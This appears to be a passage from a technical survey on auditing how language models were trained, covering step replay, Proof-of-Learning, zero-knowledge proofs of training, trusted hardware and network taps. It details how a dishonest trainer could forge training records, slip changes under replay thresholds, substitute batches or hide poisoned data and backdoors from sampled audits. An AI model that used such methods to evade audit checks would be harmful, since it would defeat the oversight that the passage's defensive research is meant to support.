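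The formula also assumes that the auditor chooses steps one at a time. If the auditor chooses whole blocks of 100 steps, a trainer can put 100 false steps in the same block and reduce the chance of detection from 63% to 1%. Choosing single steps avoids this but takes more work. An auditor who had only OPEN-1B's published checkpoints would have to replay about 37% of the run to reach a random 1% of its steps. The auditor can also compare each of the extra replayed steps with its published hash.

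### Using the training log to choose steps

Xia and colleagues tried to make sampling more efficient by checking suspicious steps more often. Their system, ReplayAudit, is for clients who pay another company to fine-tune a language model. The company might skip updates, substitute a cheaper model or invent its training log. The company trains with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

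The company and the auditor agree on the data and settings before training. During the run, the company commits to a record of each step and regularly saves the full training state. It then seals the record by giving the auditor a final hash. Once the record is sealed, a public source of random numbers determines which steps the auditor will replay. The researchers' prototype used random numbers generated on the local machine instead.

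If an auditor picks 10 steps at random from a 200-step run, the chance of picking at least one false step is 5% when the run contains one, 23% when it contains five and 41% when it contains ten. The auditor has to replay from an earlier saved state, so each check also covers any steps between that state and the chosen step. In one test with five false steps and a saved state every five steps, this raised the chance of replaying at least one false step from 23% to 55%.

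ReplayAudit ranks the steps by how unusual their logged values are, using the change in the loss since the previous step and the size of the weight update. About 80% of the checks go to the most unusual 15% of steps, and the rest can go to any step not yet chosen. ReplayAudit does not treat an unusual value as evidence of cheating, because only a replay can establish that a step is false.

The ranking helped detect raised learning rates but not skipped updates. Xia and colleagues altered five steps in each of several 200-step runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. When they quadrupled the learning rate at those steps, three of the five were among the most unusual 15% of steps in every run. When they skipped the updates instead, only one of the 15 skipped steps in three runs was in that group.

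They then measured what this meant for the cost of an audit, using 100-step runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For each kind of cheating, they calculated how many steps an auditor must choose to have at least a 90% chance of picking a false one:

| What the company did | Steps to choose at random | Steps to choose with the ranking | Change in audit time with the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied the learning rate by four at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
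| Multiplied the learning rate by four at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
| Skipped 5 updates | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

The researchers could calculate these numbers only because they knew which steps were false. A real auditor would not know how many steps to choose, or whether the ranking would help. A company could also log ordinary-looking values for its false steps. A replay would expose the invented values, but the ranking would make the auditor less likely to replay those steps.

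In a full trial, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps. They falsified the loss at step 19 and the update size at step 35, and skipped the update at step 51. The auditing program used the ranking to help choose ten steps, accepted the first seven it checked and then rejected step 35, where the logged update size was zero but the replay produced about 0.085. The program then stopped, and the researchers used separate targeted checks to confirm that it could also detect the changes at steps 19 and 51.

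The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training, even though it stopped at the first mismatch. Deterministic training and record-keeping together made the company's training steps 13–50% slower for the 7-billion-parameter model, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts. Record-keeping added less than 1%, and determinism caused the rest. Replays matched exactly for all 2,100 steps tested on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, but the auditor needed the same type of GPU and the same software as the company.

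### Replaying steps during the run

Auditors who replay steps after a run depend on the trainer to keep enough saved states. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *TRAINING WITNESSES*, reduce the storage needed by replaying randomly chosen steps while training is still under way. A recording program on the trainer's machines copies the state before each update and deletes the copy if it does not select that update for replay. Liu and Sharma want to let researchers prove how they trained a model without readers repeating the work.

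The program also fingerprints the weights after every update. Liu and Sharma wanted to keep the record short and quick to produce and check, so they use a cheap method known as a sketch. They multiply each weight matrix W by a fixed matrix Q that has fewer columns than W, then hash the smaller result:

fingerprint = H(WQ)

For example, suppose a row of W contains two weights, 3 and 5, and Q has a single column containing 0.6 and 0.8. The product is

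3 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.8

Changing only one of the weights always changes this result, so an attacker who wants to hide a change has to alter both in the right proportion. Replacing them with 3.8 and 4.4, for instance, gives 5.8 again. If a randomly chosen Q has c columns, an attacker almost always has to alter at least c + 1 weights in each affected row to leave the result unchanged. But a single neuron can have thousands of weights, so the sketch alone does not rule out a carefully designed edit to one neuron.

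The sketches link the end of one step to the start of the next, but only the random replays check whether the trainer followed the declared procedure within a step. The limit Liu and Sharma prove on a cheater's chance of success therefore depends on how many updates are false, and a single false step is again the hardest to catch.

The program also records two hashes of each batch. One lets other people check whether the training data included a particular text, such as a question from a test later used to evaluate the model.

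Liu and Sharma tried the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, including models split across several GPUs. For the 2-billion-parameter model, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

These low overheads depend on trusting a program that runs on the trainer's own machines. The more secure version of the system runs the recorder in software that produces a cryptographic proof that the recorder worked correctly. The faster version hides its secret keys inside an obfuscated program, whose code is deliberately hard to understand. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot imitate this program, copy its code or modify it without invalidating the record. This assumption is risky because researchers have repeatedly extracted keys from programs protected this way, and the trainer fully controls the machine. A trainer who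 got the keys could sign a false record without doing the replays.

### Settling a disagreement

When an auditor reports a mismatch, the trainer may say that the auditor made the mistake. A neutral referee could repeat the whole step, but that might require an expensive machine. *Verde* describes how to reduce such a dispute to a single operation that a referee with little computing power can check. Gensyn researchers and their colleagues designed the method for clients who give the same job to two or more companies and get different answers.

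The method builds on a procedure that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published in 2013 for ordinary programs. Suppose two parties start from the same state and end with different weights after 80,957 steps. The referee compares their hashes at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the parties first disagreed in the second half; otherwise, they first disagreed in the first half. The referee then repeats the comparison at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After at most 17 rounds, only one step remains, because 2¹⁷ (131,072) is greater than 80,957.

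Verde uses fewer rounds by comparing many hashes at once. If it divides the disputed section into 20 parts each round, it needs only four rounds for a run of this length. The two parties have to re-run the disputed section in each round to produce more closely spaced hashes, but this adds up to less than 6% of the original training. With 100 parts per round, the total falls to about 1%, though the saved states for an 8-billion-parameter model would take up several terabytes. OPEN-1B already has a hash for every step, so a referee could find the first disputed step by comparing two lists of hashes.

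Verde then looks inside that step. Each party lists the step's operations in order, such as matrix multiplications and additions, with hashes of the numbers that go into and come out of each one. These lists form a Merkle tree whose root is the hash the party gave for that step, so neither party can change its account at this stage. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ and checks what is different:

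- **The operation itself.** The referee looks at the client's description of the model to see which operation belongs there.
- **The input.** If the input came from the saved state, the referee asks for a Merkle proof that it belongs to that state. If it came from an earlier operation, the referee looks up the output that both parties recorded for that operation.
- **The output.** Both parties agree on the operation and its input, so the referee performs the operation and sees whose output is correct.

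The referee needs to do some of the model's arithmetic only if the disagreement is about the output. According to *Verde*, a single operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee can also divide a large matrix multiplication into pieces that each need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

This works only if honest parties always get identical bits. Otherwise, the referee could blame an honest party whose GPU rounded a number differently.

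Verde guarantees that the referee will accept the right answer if at least one party is honest. If all the parties are dishonest and give different answers, the referee will accept one of the wrong answers. If they all give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute for the referee to settle. The parties therefore need to be unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, as they might if they all rented machines from the same data centre.

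The client also has to pay at least two companies to do the whole job. Someone auditing OPEN-1B could use the same procedure to settle a dispute over one step without paying for a second full run, but only after an honest auditor had replayed that step and found a mismatch.

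## Auditing when the replay matches only approximately

Most training runs are not deterministic, and an auditor often has a different GPU from the trainer's. A replay then produces weights that are close to the recorded ones but not identical, and the auditor has to decide how large a difference to accept.

### The Proof-of-Learning test

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed the best-known test of this kind. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove who had trained it. During the run, the trainer saves the weights every k steps and records the settings and the examples in each batch. The auditor loads the weights saved at step t, repeats the next k steps, and compares the result, W′, with the weights the trainer saved at step t + k. The replay passes if

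‖W′ − Wₜ₊ₖ‖ ≤ δ

where the threshold δ is the largest distance the auditor will tolerate.

The auditor needs two measurements to set δ. One is the largest error that appears when someone honestly repeats the same steps. The other is the distance between two finished models that have the same design and training data but different starting weights and batch order. The threshold has to lie between them:

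largest honest error < δ < distance between independent models

Replaying a single training step of a small image classifier gave an error of about 0.1% of the distance between independent models. Repeating all 78,000 steps from the same starting weights gave an error of 95.5%, so the second model was nearly as far from the first as an unrelated model would be. PyTorch's deterministic operations only reduced the error to 56.9%. The auditor therefore has to start each short replay from the trainer's saved weights so that errors don't build up.

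### What a looser threshold lets through

The upper limit rules out unrelated models, but a tampered copy of the same model can be much closer to the original. Suppose an auditor replays ten honest steps and ten tampered ones and gets these distances:

```
honest:    1  1  1  2  2  2  3  3  4  5
tampered:  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10 11 12
```

| Threshold | Honest steps rejected | Tampered steps accepted |
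|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 |

No threshold separates honest training steps from tampered ones, and a trainer who knows the threshold can try to keep every change below it. False alarms also add up over a long audit. If 99.9% of honest steps pass and the auditor replays 1,000 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. An auditor who wants to avoid accusing honest trainers has to loosen the threshold further.

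The right threshold also depends on the trainer's machine. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the error from replaying single steps of four small models, the largest with 5.7 million weights. For a model that recognises handwritten digits, the largest errors were roughly:

| Software setting | Replay on the same type of GPU | Replay on another type of GPU |
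|---|---|---|
| Autotuning on | 0.00000001 | 0.0000001 |
| Deterministic | 0 | 0.000001 |

Training the same model in bfloat16 raised the largest error to 0.000066. An auditor who measured the noise on one GPU and set the threshold at 0.00000001 could therefore reject an honest trainer who used another GPU or number format.

### Why Proof-of-Learning failed

Other researchers soon made false records that passed the Proof-of-Learning test and took less computation than real training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues found that those records passed only under certain settings of the test. They then made false records that passed under a wider range of settings and took far less computation. Several members of this team had also worked on the original test.

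One reason for the failure is that nobody has an accurate model of the noise in training. The original test used one threshold for the whole run, assuming the noise behaved the same way at every step. But the noise depends on the current weights, the settings, the software and the hardware, so a threshold loose enough for the noisiest honest step is too loose for the others.

Fang and colleagues proved that each step has a smallest threshold that accepts a chosen share of honest replays, such as 99%. Given an assumption about how the attacker behaves, there is also a largest threshold that keeps the share of accepted forgeries below a chosen limit. If the second threshold is smaller than the first, no threshold can meet both goals. The proof does not include a method for finding either threshold.

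They also suggested a better rule, which compares the difference between two updates with the size of the updates themselves. If g is the recorded change in the weights and g′ is the replayed change, the replay passes if

‖g − g′‖ < ‖g‖ and ‖g − g′‖ < ‖g′‖

This rule stopped every attack known at the time. It also keeps the angle between the two updates below 60 degrees, so they cannot point in opposite directions. But the updates can still differ substantially within that limit, and Fang and colleagues did not claim the rule was the best possible.

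The other theoretical gap concerns how much computation a forgery requires. Jia and colleagues had argued that working backwards from a finished model to a plausible training record would take at least as much computation as training the model. Fang and colleagues pointed out that a thief already has the finished weights, which the original trainer lacked at the start, and might be able to use them to forge a record with less computation. Nobody has proved that such a shortcut is impossible, and doing so would require solving open problems in the theory of how neural networks learn. Fang and colleagues tried to find one and failed. The attacks that worked exploited the loose threshold and the rule for choosing which steps to check.

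Under that rule, the auditor had to replay the largest updates in each pass through the data, so a trainer who knew the rule could influence the auditor's choice. Choosing steps at random after the trainer has committed to the record avoids this.

Even a proof that forging a training record costs at least as much as training would not protect users from a backdoor. A thief forges a record to avoid paying for training, but someone hiding poisoned data may be willing to spend more than the original run cost.

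### Testing what a model has just read

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a cheaper check that the auditor can apply to every part of a run. It relies on the fact that a language model is slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on than similar text it has never seen. They measured this advantage for a text d and weights W as

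memory(d, W) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on d

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.20 both on unseen texts and on the texts it will train on next, so its memory score for the latter is 0. After training, its loss is 3.10 on unseen texts and 3.04 on the texts it just trained on, so the score rises to 0.06. If the trainer invented the second checkpoint or trained on other data, the score will not rise as expected.

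Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the memory score for each portion of the data was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then slowly declined. The same pattern appeared in published checkpoints of the Pythia models and was clearer in larger models. It was weaker near the end of training, when each update changes the weights less.

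The auditor can also estimate how much of the declared data the trainer skipped:

1. The auditor finds the score change that 10% of unseen texts fall below.
2. Texts that the trainer skipped should behave like unseen ones. If the trainer skipped half of the declared texts, at least about 5% of them should fall below that line.
3. If only 1% of the declared texts fall below it, the trainer probably skipped no more than about 10%.

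In the GPT-2 tests, this method could distinguish complete training from training that had skipped as little as 5% of the data. Testing 1% of the texts adds as little as 1.3% to the computation used by the original run. This figure assumes that running a model on a text takes a third as much computation as training on it, and it excludes replaying any steps that look suspicious.

The test is much weaker against undeclared additions, because the auditor can't measure the model's memory of a text without having the text. Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code to one of the 18 portions, increasing its size by 5%, and the memory test showed no difference. But the addition caused an unusually large change in the weights, so the auditor knew where to look, and a replay confirmed the addition.

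A smaller addition might not cause a noticeable change. The extra code came to about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to backdoor Souly and colleagues' largest model. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or small amounts of copyrighted text, and that small direct edits to the weights could also go undetected.

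### Can two datasets explain the same weights?

Approximate matching is also a problem if the trainer can find different data that would have produced almost the same update. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argued that this is possible because each update uses the average gradient of a batch. In a model with one weight, a batch with gradients of 1 and 5 has the same average as a batch with gradients of 2 and 4. A trainer could therefore replace one batch with the other in the record, leave the weights unchanged, and still pass an audit.

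This is harder with a real model because the averages have to agree for millions of weights at once. But if the auditor allows even a tiny error, the averages only have to agree approximately. Thudi and colleagues proved that, however small the allowed error, a substitute becomes almost certain to exist as batches grow, provided that both datasets come from the same source. They also found usable substitutes for standard image models.

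*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues, 2023) requires an exact match and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers found conditions under which no other set of samples could have produced the recorded weights at a given step. Auditors can check these conditions quickly on real checkpoints, and every checkpoint the researchers sampled met them. In a talk on the work, Baluta presented the test as a way for courts to settle copyright disputes between artists and AI companies.

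Suliman and colleagues tested how well the known substitution methods worked. When they replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in 32-bit and fp16 training, and about 100 times in bfloat16. An auditor who had measured the noise properly would have caught these substitutions easily.

Replacing one example in a batch of 100 was harder to detect. In bfloat16, the error was sometimes no larger than the noise in honest training when the model already predicted the example well, because such an example has a small gradient and hardly affects the batch's average. Errors were larger early in training. In a run with many passes through the data, the trainer has to replace the example every time it appears.

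Language-model training often uses each document only once, in a large batch. A typical OPEN-1B step used about 3,500 documents, so replacing one might change the update very little. Suliman and colleagues' models were much smaller, and their results do not show that an approximate audit could protect a single document in a run the size of OPEN-1B's.

Exact matching does not entirely rule out substitutes either. According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta and colleagues' proof covers only the substitution methods known at the time. The difficulty is easiest to see in a model with one weight, w, that predicts y from x. For one common measure of error, the gradient is (wx − y)x. If w = 1, two different examples can give exactly the same update:

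```
x = 2, y = 1:     (2 − 1) × 2 = 2
x = 1, y = −1:    (1 + 1) × 1 = 2
```

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, for simple models of this kind, the examples that exactly match a given nonzero update have measure zero. An example drawn at random from a continuous range therefore has zero probability of matching, although someone can still find a match by solving an equation. Even with a tolerance, the matching examples occupy only a small part of the range.

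Suliman and colleagues showed that, for simple neural networks, there can be infinitely many exact substitutes if the inputs may be any numbers. A usable substitute must also be valid data. In an image, for instance, every pixel must be a whole number from 0 to 255. The researchers suspect that finding a valid substitute is computationally infeasible, but they have not proved it.

They also considered it unrealistic to always require an exact match, since the auditor may not have the original hardware. RepOps and CertiSum have since made exact matching possible across different chips, though they make computation slower.

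### What this means for deletion claims

Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR can require a company to delete someone's data. If the company has already trained a model on that data, it may also have to remove the data's influence on the model, which is called machine unlearning. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the data, while approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights until they are close to what retraining would have produced.

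Thudi and colleagues argue that a close match between weights cannot by itself prove that a company deleted a person's data. If the original weights could plausibly have come from training without that data, the company could leave the model unchanged and claim that it had complied. A trainer could use the same argument to deny having used a copyrighted book. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to check how the company produced the new model rather than rely on its weights.

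Published batch hashes prevent a trainer from swapping in other data after a deletion request, even if that data produces similar gradients. Choi and colleagues propose a related safeguard in which a hash of the whole dataset helps determine the starting weights and the data order. Changing one document then changes the order of all of them, so the old checkpoints no longer match the altered dataset.

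Neither method helps if the trainer commits to a harmless document and secretly trains on a private one. The auditor then has to replay the training step, and an exact replay is much more likely to reveal the switch than an approximate one. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against two known methods of approximate substitution, but other methods may still work.

Exact duplicates are an unavoidable exception. If two people supplied the same photograph and one of them asks for its deletion, the company can truthfully say that the other copy would have produced the same model. A replay can't settle whether the company must still retrain, because that is a legal question.

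### Comparing gradients instead of weights

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system meant to make approximate matching safer by checking the pattern of errors as well as their total size. The system is designed for clients who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The client specifies the data and settings, and the company commits to its saved training states before learning which parts of the run the auditors will replay.

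For each part they check, the auditors replay the steps and then calculate two gradients on the same batch, one from their own final weights and one from the company's. They compare the gradients value by value and sort the differences by size. The differences must stay within limits at 23 points in this ranking, from the 1st percentile to the largest.

A single overall distance can hide a large change in a few places. Suppose honest noise changes each of a million gradient values by 0.001, giving a Euclidean distance of 1. If an attacker also changes one value by 0.5, the distance rises only to about 1.12, which a threshold of 1.5 would allow. But the largest individual difference rises from 0.001 to 0.5, so a limit on that difference would reveal the change.

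Su and colleagues set the limits by repeating honest training on ten GPU models, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. They recorded the largest differences and multiplied them by three to leave a safety margin. The tests covered two language models, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen and BERT-large, as well as an image classifier and the image generator Stable Diffusion. In most tests, they trained only a small part of the model. For Qwen, this was usually a single matrix of 24.9 million weights.

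Even without the safety margin, the limits rejected at most 0.433% of 3,000 honest steps. With the margin, limits from one setup rejected at most 1.1% of honest replays in another. Su and colleagues then altered 200 of 1,000 parts of a run in four ways: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing at lower precision than declared, and changing the input data. OVIG rejected every altered part and none of the honest ones.

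They also simulated a company that knew the limits and pushed the model as far as it could towards chosen wrong answers. With no check, this changed 86 of 100 predictions about which Qwen had been least certain. It still changed 86 when the company had to pass a version of Choi and colleagues' memory test, but none when it had to pass OVIG. A weight-distance test modelled on Proof-of-Learning also prevented every change when the auditors checked single steps, but none when they replayed 2,000 steps at a time. OVIG still prevented every change at 2,000 steps. The company had only 100 training steps to influence the model, so the experiment does not rule out a larger effect from tiny permitted changes over a long run.

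Su and colleagues estimated OVIG's overhead for a million-step run training the single Qwen matrix, with five auditors checking 5% of the run in parts of 2,000 steps. OVIG would add 14.3% to the computation, not counting the work of setting the limits. The company would have to store 46 GiB of training states, compared with 91 TiB if it saved every step. They also estimated that Srivastava and colleagues' method of recording rounding decisions would need over 1,000 times as much storage as OVIG and 4.75 times as much extra computation.

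Like any audit by sampling, OVIG can miss a single false part. With 25 of 500 parts checked, as in this example, the company would have a 95% chance of escaping detection. OVIG deters cheating by requiring a deposit, about $493 here, which the company loses if it fails the audit. An attacker who expects to gain much more than that from a backdoor could accept the risk.

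## Checking a run whose data and weights stay secret

An auditor cannot replay a training step without the batch and the weights, and most developers will release neither. A developer can keep both secret and still offer evidence through a mathematical proof, a report signed by a chip, or records from equipment that the auditor controls. The auditor then has to trust the cryptography, the chip's manufacturer, or whoever guards the equipment.

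### Proving one matrix multiplication

A zero-knowledge proof establishes that someone did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about it. Training a language model consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a proof of training consists largely of proofs like the following one. Suppose the trainer multiplies two secret matrices, A and B, and gets C:

```
A = 1  2      B = 5  6      C = 19  22
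    3  4          7  8          43  50
```

1. **Commitment.** The trainer publishes a commitment to each matrix. These commitments have a special property: the trainer can later prove the value of a weighted sum of the entries without revealing the entries themselves.
2. **Constraints.** The trainer writes the multiplication as equations that the hidden numbers must satisfy, one for each entry of C. The last one is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. A large matrix has millions of entries, so checking every equation would take as much work as the multiplication.
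3. **Combining the constraints.** The auditor picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, which merge all the equations into one. The number 2 combines the rows of A, as −1 times the first row plus 2 times the second, which gives (5, 6). The number 3 combines the columns of B, as −2 times the first plus 3 times the second, which gives (8, 10). Combining C both ways gives 100, and 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 is also 100.
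4. **Shrinking the sum.** In a real model this sum has thousands of products, so the two parties use a method called sumcheck to shorten it. The trainer sends the formula g(x) = 40 + 18x + 2x², which equals the first product when x is 0 and the second when x is 1. The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, then picks another random number, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 144.
5. **Opening the commitments.** The trainer proves that the matching weighted sums of A and B are 9 and 16. Their product is 144, so the auditor accepts.

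If the trainer had changed the 50 in C to 51, the combined value would have been 106. The trainer would then have needed a false formula with g(0) + g(1) = 106, and a false formula of this type agrees with the true one for at most two values of x. Real systems pick x from about 2²⁵⁴ possibilities, so the check would almost certainly detect the change.

Each round of sumcheck halves the number of products, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. Numbers such as 100 and 144 would reveal something about the matrices, so a zero-knowledge system hides them behind commitments too. The system can also replace the auditor's random choices with hashes of everything the trainer has sent so far, so that anyone can check the proof later. For operations such as exponentials, the trainer proves that each hidden input-output pair appears in a public table.

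### What current systems prove, and at what cost

Proofs of this kind now cover language models, but mostly for fine-tuning. One example is VeriLoRA, the system described in *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from single steps to a whole run. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the finished model instead and left training out of the proof.

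| System | What a valid proof certifies | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step correctly turned the committed weights and batch into the new weights. | 122–249 seconds per step, plus 156–554 seconds for commitments |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | The final model came from a named public model, through the declared procedure, using batches from a committed dataset within agreed quotas. | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step |
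| zkLLMPoT | The committed model gets a certain score on texts that the auditor chose after the commitment. | 41–59 seconds for models of 1.1–1.5 billion parameters, 131 seconds for 13 billion |

VeriLoRA's times are for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters on one A100 GPU, with one training example per step. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey with new measurements, reports that proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. For the slowest model, proofs and commitments for 1,000 steps would take about nine days. Liao and colleagues reported that an auditor can check a proof in under four seconds, about 1.5% of the proving time, but Xia and colleagues measured 14–31%.

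VeriLoRA does not prove how the company chose each batch, so the company could leave out part of a customer's dataset and still produce a valid proof for every step. Verifiable Fine-Tuning also proves the selection, and it combines the proofs of all the steps into one certificate of 4–6 MB. Its times are lower than VeriLoRA's, but they are hard to compare because, as Xia and colleagues note, Akgül and colleagues do not report the size of the model.

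zkLLMPoT is cheaper because it proves only one pass through the finished model, however long the training took. The trainer commits to the weights before seeing the auditor's texts and therefore cannot tune the model to them. But the proof contains no information about the training data. A model with a backdoor would get a normal score unless the auditor happened to include the trigger. Liang and colleagues also calculated their times by adding up tests of separate operations on artificial data, and the proof applies to a copy of the model whose weights they had rounded to integers.

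Proofs of ordinary training, in which every weight can change, exist only for much smaller models. Liang and colleagues cite a system called Kaizen that needs 882 seconds to prove one step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025) that a trainer can prove every step and still have picked a random seed that biases the model. They propose proving that the final model is close to the best possible one, but their method works only for convex problems, which have no local optima worse than the global one. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the remedy there is still to take the seed from an unpredictable public event.

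Proofs can also help an auditor search a private dataset. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the trainer commits to the data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then request a calculation on the hidden data or weights, along with a proof that the result is correct. For example, they could find out how many documents contain a suspected trigger phrase without reading any of them.

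### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

The proofs in the example work because whole-number arithmetic is exact, but GPUs round their results. Suppose an honest trainer's GPU rounds the 50 in C to 49. That entry counts six times in the combined value, so the auditor gets 94 instead of 100 and rejects the trainer. Allowing a tolerance would not help, because real systems multiply each entry by random numbers of up to 77 digits, which can turn even the smallest rounding error into any number.

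Existing systems avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers before proving anything. The proof then covers a slightly different calculation from a normal GPU run. If the trainer used ordinary GPU arithmetic for the real run, the results would diverge, and the proof would certify weights that nobody uses. The trainer can instead release the weights from the whole-number calculation, though this lowers the model's quality somewhat. Akgül and colleagues report a 2–3% rise in perplexity.

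Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving that the GPU rounded correctly after every multiplication and addition. Their method splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and they estimate that it takes about 90 constraints per operation. One large matrix multiplication in a 405-billion-parameter Llama model would need about 50 trillion constraints, which is far too many, so the auditor would check only 4,605 randomly chosen entries of the result.

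If 1% of the entries were wrong, this sample would miss them all about once in 10²⁰ audits. But as with sampled training steps, a small edit is much harder to catch. The result in the example has 33.6 million entries, and the sample would miss a single wrong one more than 99.9% of the time.

Cryptographers are also trying to adapt the proofs to inexact arithmetic, as in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026). Another option is to use models that already compute with integers, as OPEN-1B's linear layers do. Attestable, a company listed by Xia and colleagues, reports proving the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on one H100, using 8-bit integers. An earlier system took about 0.39 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model on an older GPU. Both figures are for running a finished model, but training also requires proofs of the gradients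 and updates.

### Hardware that signs a report of its software

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory, so that the machine's owner cannot read or change them. It can also produce an attestation, which is a signed report of the software it is running:

1. Before each piece of software starts, the hardware hashes it and adds the hash to a running value:

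   new value = H(old value, hash of the next piece)

2. The auditor sends a fresh random number, so that the trainer cannot reuse an old report.
3. The chip signs the running value and the random number with a private key that never leaves it.
4. The auditor checks that the manufacturer vouches for the key, then compares the value with the one that the declared software should give.

The report contains only a hash, so the auditor must still connect that hash to readable source code. If the software has a reproducible build, the auditor can compile the source and check whether the result's hash matches the one in the report.

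Aguirre and Millet used a simpler security chip, the Trusted Platform Module found in most servers, for a joint project of the security company Mithril Security and the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Their prototype, AICert, ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and required the training data to be publicly available online. No third party had audited it, and nobody had tested it against attacks. They wrote that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning had not introduced a backdoor, but acknowledged that the project did not address poisoned data.

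An attestation identifies the program and can include a hash of the data that the program read, but it would be just as valid if that data were poisoned.

Recent NVIDIA GPUs extend this protection from the main processor to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the slowdown on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Training took 13% longer for a 41-billion-parameter model and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters. In an 8-bit format, the 41-billion-parameter model took 24% longer. All of the extra time came from encrypting data sent between GPUs.

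Confidential computing slowed finished models by 1–3% with carefully configured software and by 30–40% with standard software. On an older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that two models generated 17.7% and 21.1% fewer tokens per second.

These tests used at most one server, while the largest training runs use thousands of GPUs. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks the direct route between GPUs in different servers, so data has to pass through the CPUs. They did not measure how much this would slow a large run. The mode also disables the timers that autotuning software normally uses, which gives trainers another reason to fix the kernels in advance.

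Older GPUs have no such protection, and running a whole large model inside a protected processor is usually too slow. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) keeps the weights, optimizer values and random numbers in the protected processor and sends the heavy gradient calculations to an ordinary GPU. The protected processor then repeats a random sample of those calculations to catch a GPU that returns false results.

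Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from several generations of attested hardware, including, in some cases, the keys that sign attestations. Many of the attacks required physical access to the machine, and a trainer who owns the data centre has that access. With a stolen key, a trainer could sign a report for software that never ran. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured only the hardware's speed and assumed it was secure.

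### Why the trainer's own records are not enough

When a model's weights are secret, even flawless hashes and proofs for every step can show only that the declared training run is genuine, not that it was the only run or that customers are using its result. A company could declare a small, harmless model that it trained on a few machines while the rest of its cluster trained a much larger one. If the weights were public, a user could hash the model and compare it with the record.

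To detect a fabricated or misleading record, the auditor needs evidence that the trainer did not produce. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose collecting it from the cables between the training machines, which constantly exchange gradients and weights. A device called a network tap would copy the data passing through a cable and hash the copy. If the run is deterministic, the trainer can reproduce exactly the same traffic by repeating a training step. If the cluster had secretly been doing something else, it would have sent different data, and the hashes would not match.

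Their design combines these taps with commitments and zero-knowledge proofs:

1. **Before training**, the trainer publishes a commitment to the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights, w₀:

   commitment = H(H(procedure), dataset root, w₀ root)

The trainer commits to the dataset and can also commit to limits, such as a maximum amount of computation. At the start, the auditor picks random documents from the committed dataset, and the trainer runs one step on them and proves that it followed the procedure. During training, the trainer publishes Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, while the taps record the traffic. For an audit, the auditor first signs the record so that the trainer can no longer change it, then picks random steps and values. The trainer repeats those calculations and proves that they match the procedure, the published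 roots and the recorded traffic.

Each proof also updates a running total of the computation used and fails if the total exceeds the declared limit. The auditor learns neither the weights nor the model's design.

The tap can be a simple device that the auditor owns and installs, or a programmable network card that signs its own reports. The network card is easier to add to existing clusters, but the auditor has to trust its manufacturer, as with any attested chip.

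### What the design would cost and what it leaves out

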